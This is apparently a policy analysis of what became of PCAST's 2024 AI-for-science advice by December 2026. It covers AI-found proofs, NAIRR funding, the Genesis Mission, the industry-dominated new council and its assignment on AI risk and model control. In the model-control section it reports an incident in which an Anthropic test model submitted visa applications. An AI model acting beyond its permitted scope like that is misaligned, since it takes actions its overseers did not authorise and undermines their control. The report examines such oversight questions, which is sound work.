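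On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published both on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case the year before.

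PCAST described the AI of 2024 as weak at creativity, analysis and high-level strategy. It expected people to keep supplying those abilities, and thought AI-assisted science would often beat fully automated science in the near and medium term. In mathematics, that division of labor was out of date within three years. OpenAI's models found the proof, and much of the human work came afterwards. The company called its new manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

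People were still in charge in some ways. In September 2026, 10,000 AI agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reported that the agents worked on their own but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Tao still saw a large role for people. Willison (2026) quotes an account of Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which people take the creative parts of a large project and AI does most of the technical work. The local smoothing proof is hard to reconcile with this idea, because finding such a proof is creative work. PCAST's view that people *should* direct research can't be refuted by a proof, because it is a judgment about what science is for.

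Outside mathematics, people seem to be keeping closer control. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* described how more than 1,800 scientists used ChatGPT. It found that they stayed involved after handing tasks over, although 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. They all used OpenAI's own product, so they may not be typical of scientists.

Tao's remark has held up better. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced far more new results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* than mathematicians could quickly check by hand. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372, of which 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, three results had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for advanced mathematics. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in its language,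 but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem.

Materials science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that can check a mathematical proof in full. A predicted superconductor still has to be tested in a laboratory, so the speed of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly AI will produce the materials on PCAST's first slide.

The events of 2026 also bear on PCAST's fear of dependence on a few providers. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes result cost "millions of dollars". Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results cost much less, very roughly $100 to $1,000 each, but they too came from a model that OpenAI had not released. For an outside mathematician, access to the model was a bigger obstacle than the cost of running it. Only ten of the 372 results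 came with the instructions given to the model, which makes the work harder to reproduce.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offered up to 200,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT, including its most advanced public models. The offer eases the unequal access that worried PCAST, but it could make more scientists dependent on a single company.

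## What became of the 2024 advice, and the AI risk report ordered in 2026

By December 2026 the government had done something about nearly every subject PCAST raised in 2024, but usually by continuing work that was already under way, which makes it hard to credit the advice. The NAIRR pilot, for example, began three months before PCAST's report came out. The White House celebrated the report and the pilot's first release of computing resources to researchers at the same event in May 2024, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*.

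| PCAST's 2024 recommendation | Before April 2024 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand NAIRR and fund it in full | Pilot running, full plan published | Permanent operations center, but nothing near full funding |
| Open more federal data to researchers | Secure-access programs running | New NSF data programs; a bill on data guidelines in Congress |
| Support joint research with companies | Long-standing policy | More partnerships, none clearly due to PCAST |
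| Ask grant applicants for responsible-use plans | NSF and NIST research on reliable AI | No sign of a general requirement |
| Encourage new ways for people and AI to work together | Scattered experiments | Growing official interest in AI agents |

### NAIRR after the pilot

The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run a permanent operations center. A year later NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The center will run a single website where researchers can apply for computing power, data and models. It will also train users and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply the resources.

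Use of the pilot had grown in the meantime. By autumn 2025 it had served more than 400 research teams, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. By September 2026 Bruch counted about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, so the number of research teams alone may not have doubled.

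The new $35 million award is far below what PCAST wanted. It averages $7 million a year, while the task force's plan, which PCAST endorsed, put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. PCAST's report gave a rounder figure of about $500 million a year. The award and the plan cover different things, since the award pays for management and coordination and can't be spent on research or equipment, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore still depends on computing power that agencies and companies contribute separately, the weakness Terence Tao pointed out to the council in 2024.

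Congress has been slow to establish NAIRR in law. The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would do so, in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but the bill went no further in that Congress. The committee approved a new version by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who amended it, was also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would put NAIRR into law and override many state AI laws (Roll Call, 2026). Combining the two could help NAIRR pass faster, or it could tie a popular program to a much more divisive proposal. There is no sign that either version has become law. A law would only authorize the program, and Congress would still have to fund it.

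PCAST's influence on this is doubtful. When NSF announced the center, it cited the demand revealed by the pilot and did not mention PCAST. In December 2024, a House task force recommended wider access to computing for researchers. GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported NAIRR and called for it to build more partnerships with companies. With so many supporters in both parties, NAIRR would probably have survived without PCAST's report.

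### Data, partnerships and responsible use

The Action Plan came close to what PCAST had asked for on federal data. It proposed a public website for the National Secure Data Service Demonstration, one of the two secure-access programs that PCAST wanted to expand. NSF also has newer programs to build national data systems and to make existing scientific data sets more useful for AI, and the NAIRR center will work with both.

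In June 2026 the House Science Committee also approved a bill that would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines on preparing federal data for AI training, with an amendment to keep them consistent with privacy law. Better-prepared data would save researchers time. But PCAST was at least as concerned with access to sensitive records, such as health data, and the guidelines would not authorize that access.

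Partnerships with industry have multiplied. NAIRR has more than 25 private partners, and NSF has a program of regional hubs in which universities, governments, companies and charities share computing resources. PCAST set no budget or target for this recommendation, so nobody can say whether the government has met it.

The proposal for responsible-use plans has had the least success. Funding agencies have made rules about AI, but mostly for writing and reviewing grant applications. Since December 2023, NSF has encouraged applicants to say whether they used generative AI in a proposal. In 2025, NIH announced that it would not consider applications substantially written by AI, and it limited each researcher to six applications a year. These rules protect the review process but don't require scientists to explain how they will check an AI system's results, which was PCAST's concern.

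Some research on reliability lost its funding when NSF began canceling large numbers of grants in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. The canceled work included projects on detecting deepfakes, according to GovExec. But in the same series of votes in 2026, the House committee backed a bill on documenting how AI models are built and tested, and another on standards for detecting AI-generated content. PCAST's working group had started with the detection of AI-generated content in 2023 and then dropped it.

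PCAST asked agencies only to encourage new ways for people and AI to work together, so there is little specific action to trace. Officials' enthusiasm has shifted toward systems that do more on their own. In May 2026 Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, predicted that AI agents would be "transformational" for scientific discovery.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest federal program in the area covered by the 2024 report is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to connect the supercomputers at the department's national laboratories with federal scientific data, so that researchers can train foundation models for science and use AI agents to help test ideas and run experiments. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The department put Darío Gil, its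 under secretary for science, in charge.

Much of this matches *Supercharging Research*. PCAST also wanted shared computing and data, scientific foundation models, laboratory equipment run with the help of AI, and cooperation with companies. It discussed materials, computer chips and biology at length, and all three are priorities of the mission.

PCAST's advice and the Genesis Mission differ mostly in who benefits and who decides. PCAST wanted to spread access widely, so that university researchers would depend less on a few companies. The Genesis Mission is built around one department's laboratories and has national security among its aims, which brings tighter limits on who can use its systems. Its priority fields leave out social science and climate, two of PCAST's seven. However, NAIRR may help widen access. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the new operations center, told Bruch that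 NAIRR is aligned with the mission and will give the broader research community access to computing power and data.

The mission is arguably closer to PCAST's report of June 2020, whose AI section Gil's subcommittee wrote. In that report, PCAST proposed Industries of the Future Institutes, which, like the mission, would have applied AI to other fields under the Department of Energy. PCAST's ideas plausibly reached the government through Gil's career, though its influence is hard to separate from that of the department's own long experience with supercomputers and AI. In 2026, Scientific American reported, the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research. It has committed no comparable sum to NAIRR.

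### From one council to the next

President Biden's council held its last meeting on January 10, 2025, and then sent him a farewell letter, *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025). The members wrote that the government had carried out their recommendations on semiconductors and biological manufacturing, and that the Department of Homeland Security was pursuing their goals for protecting physical systems run by computers. They said only that they had enjoyed their discussions with the president about AI and had provided a report on it.

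PCAST used the letter mainly to ask for public research money. It complained that Congress had not supported Biden's recent requests, while China had raised its research spending by 10% in a year. Many members worked for companies, and they argued from that experience that corporate research cannot thrive without the inventions and trained people that public research supplies.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had requested the 2024 report, on his first day in office in January 2025. On January 23 he ordered officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The revoked order had also directed NSF to launch the NAIRR pilot, but the pilot continued. It served the new administration's aim of leading the world in AI and put no restrictions on companies.

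Also on January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14177, which set up a new PCAST. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it would have up to 24 members from industry, universities and government, and its co-chairs would be the president's science adviser and the White House official responsible for AI and cryptocurrency. The council had no announced members for more than a year. In a letter published in February by Rep. Foushee's office (2026), members of Congress complained that they could find no public record of the council's work or membership, and that the newest PCAST documents on OSTP's website dated from 2021. They asked for a formal report on the council's plans.

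Trump named the first 13 members five weeks later, on March 25. According to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies
- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase who now runs a neurotechnology company
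- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run companies developing nuclear fission and fusion
- David Friedberg, formerly of an agricultural technology company
- John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara

Martinis was the only university scientist. By contrast, eight of the 15 people who served on the council in Trump's first term were university scientists, and only two were chief executives. In April 2024, PCAST had 28 members, most of them from universities. Its members from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google were technical leaders, not the heads of those companies. Su is the only person to have served on both Biden's council and the present one. Dell had been a member under President George W. Bush.

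The co-chairs, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, described the council's job in terms of American leadership and opportunity. Sacks said the council would help the country win in AI, and Kratsios also mentioned the effects of new technology on workers. Neither statement that Taylor quotes mentions AI safety, which became the subject of the council's AI assignment seven months later.

### The assignment of October 2026

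The assignment grew out of an agreement between the White House and the industry. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the signers. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

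Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The task force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report from PCAST at its first official meeting, on October 15, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). PCAST is to assess the risks of AI in three areas.

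**Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.** AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software and exploit them quickly, and it can help defenders find and repair them. The danger is greatest where computers run physical services such as electricity, water and hospitals. PCAST can build on the previous council's report on protecting such systems.

**Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** Dual-use technologies, such as the protein-designing systems PCAST discussed briefly in 2024, have both beneficial and harmful uses. The 2025 Action Plan already included biosecurity measures, so the council does not have to persuade the administration that the problem exists.

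**"Model control and accountability"** is the broadest of the three subjects and the least familiar to PCAST. It presumably covers whether developers can keep an AI system within the limits they set, and who is responsible if they fail. A recent incident, the first the task force handled, shows why it was interested. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the incident involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents or a failure to correct them.

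The task force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter, until February 12, 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. The White House does not appear to have set a separate deadline for PCAST, but a report after that date would be too late to inform the task force's conclusions. The timetable is tight, since the 2024 report took six months even though PCAST already had a working group on generative AI when Biden requested it.

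The task force is acting without waiting for PCAST. Emil Michael, a defense official and one of its vice chairs, is building a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems to the government. Clayton is helping to run a working group on the September accord. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. If PCAST recommends incident reporting or company audits, the government will be able to say that it is already doing both, and it will be hard to show that the advice made a difference.

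PCAST seems to have published nothing about the assignment by early December 2026. There is no public list of the members drafting the report or of the outside experts they have consulted.

### Advisers from the industry they assess

Eight of the 13 members lead, led or invest in companies that develop AI or sell the chips and computing power it needs. Those companies could lose money if the report calls for strict controls, or gain customers if it calls for more AI in cyber defense. Zuckerberg, Huang and Su also attended the White House lunch on the day of the accord. If Meta and Google signed it, as Open Magazine reported, Zuckerberg and Brin may have to judge whether their own companies' promises are good enough.

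Critics of the administration's wider approach have made a similar point about self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In 2023, Daron Acemoglu had given PCAST a similar warning about the power of big technology companies. Neither was discussing PCAST's present members, but the concern applies more strongly to them because an advisory council is supposed to give the president an outside view.

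The case for industry members is that they know things the government doesn't. AI companies see their most capable models months before anyone else, along with the failures that never become public. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that officials missed foreseeable trends in AI, such as its rising demand for energy, because the government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to anticipate them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, says that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the government and others to take part.

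The institute's argument gives only limited support for having industry advisers. The institute also says that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted the trends, which is a reason to hire such analysts. And PCAST can learn what companies know without giving them a vote. In 2023 it invited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to speak alongside academic critics, and then wrote its own report.

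Still, industry members do not always protect their employers. The members from Microsoft and Google who helped write the 2024 report put their names to a warning about dependence on a few AI providers. But academics made up half of that group, and the present council has only one academic.

Federal law limits conflicts of interest but leaves a good deal of room for them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's members to be fairly balanced in their points of view. AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14177 calls for "diverse perspectives and expertise". A criminal law also bars government employees, including most outside experts who serve part-time, from working on particular matters that affect their finances.

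The criminal conflict-of-interest law does not cover very broad policy questions. When a narrower question affects a whole industry, ethics rules let members of advisory committees take part even if their employer has a stake, as long as the question does not affect the employer differently from its competitors. This exception covers only interests that come from a job, so a founder with billions of dollars in company shares could still need a waiver. Officials can grant one if they decide that the need for the person's services outweighs the conflict. It is unclear how the White House has applied these rules to the members it appointed in 2026.

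An independent check on PCAST's conclusions would therefore matter more than usual, but the obvious body to provide it, a small Commerce Department center that tests advanced AI models, is weak. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. The center's weakness gives the government more reason to ask people in the industry what they know, but also makes it harder to tell whether their answers are right.
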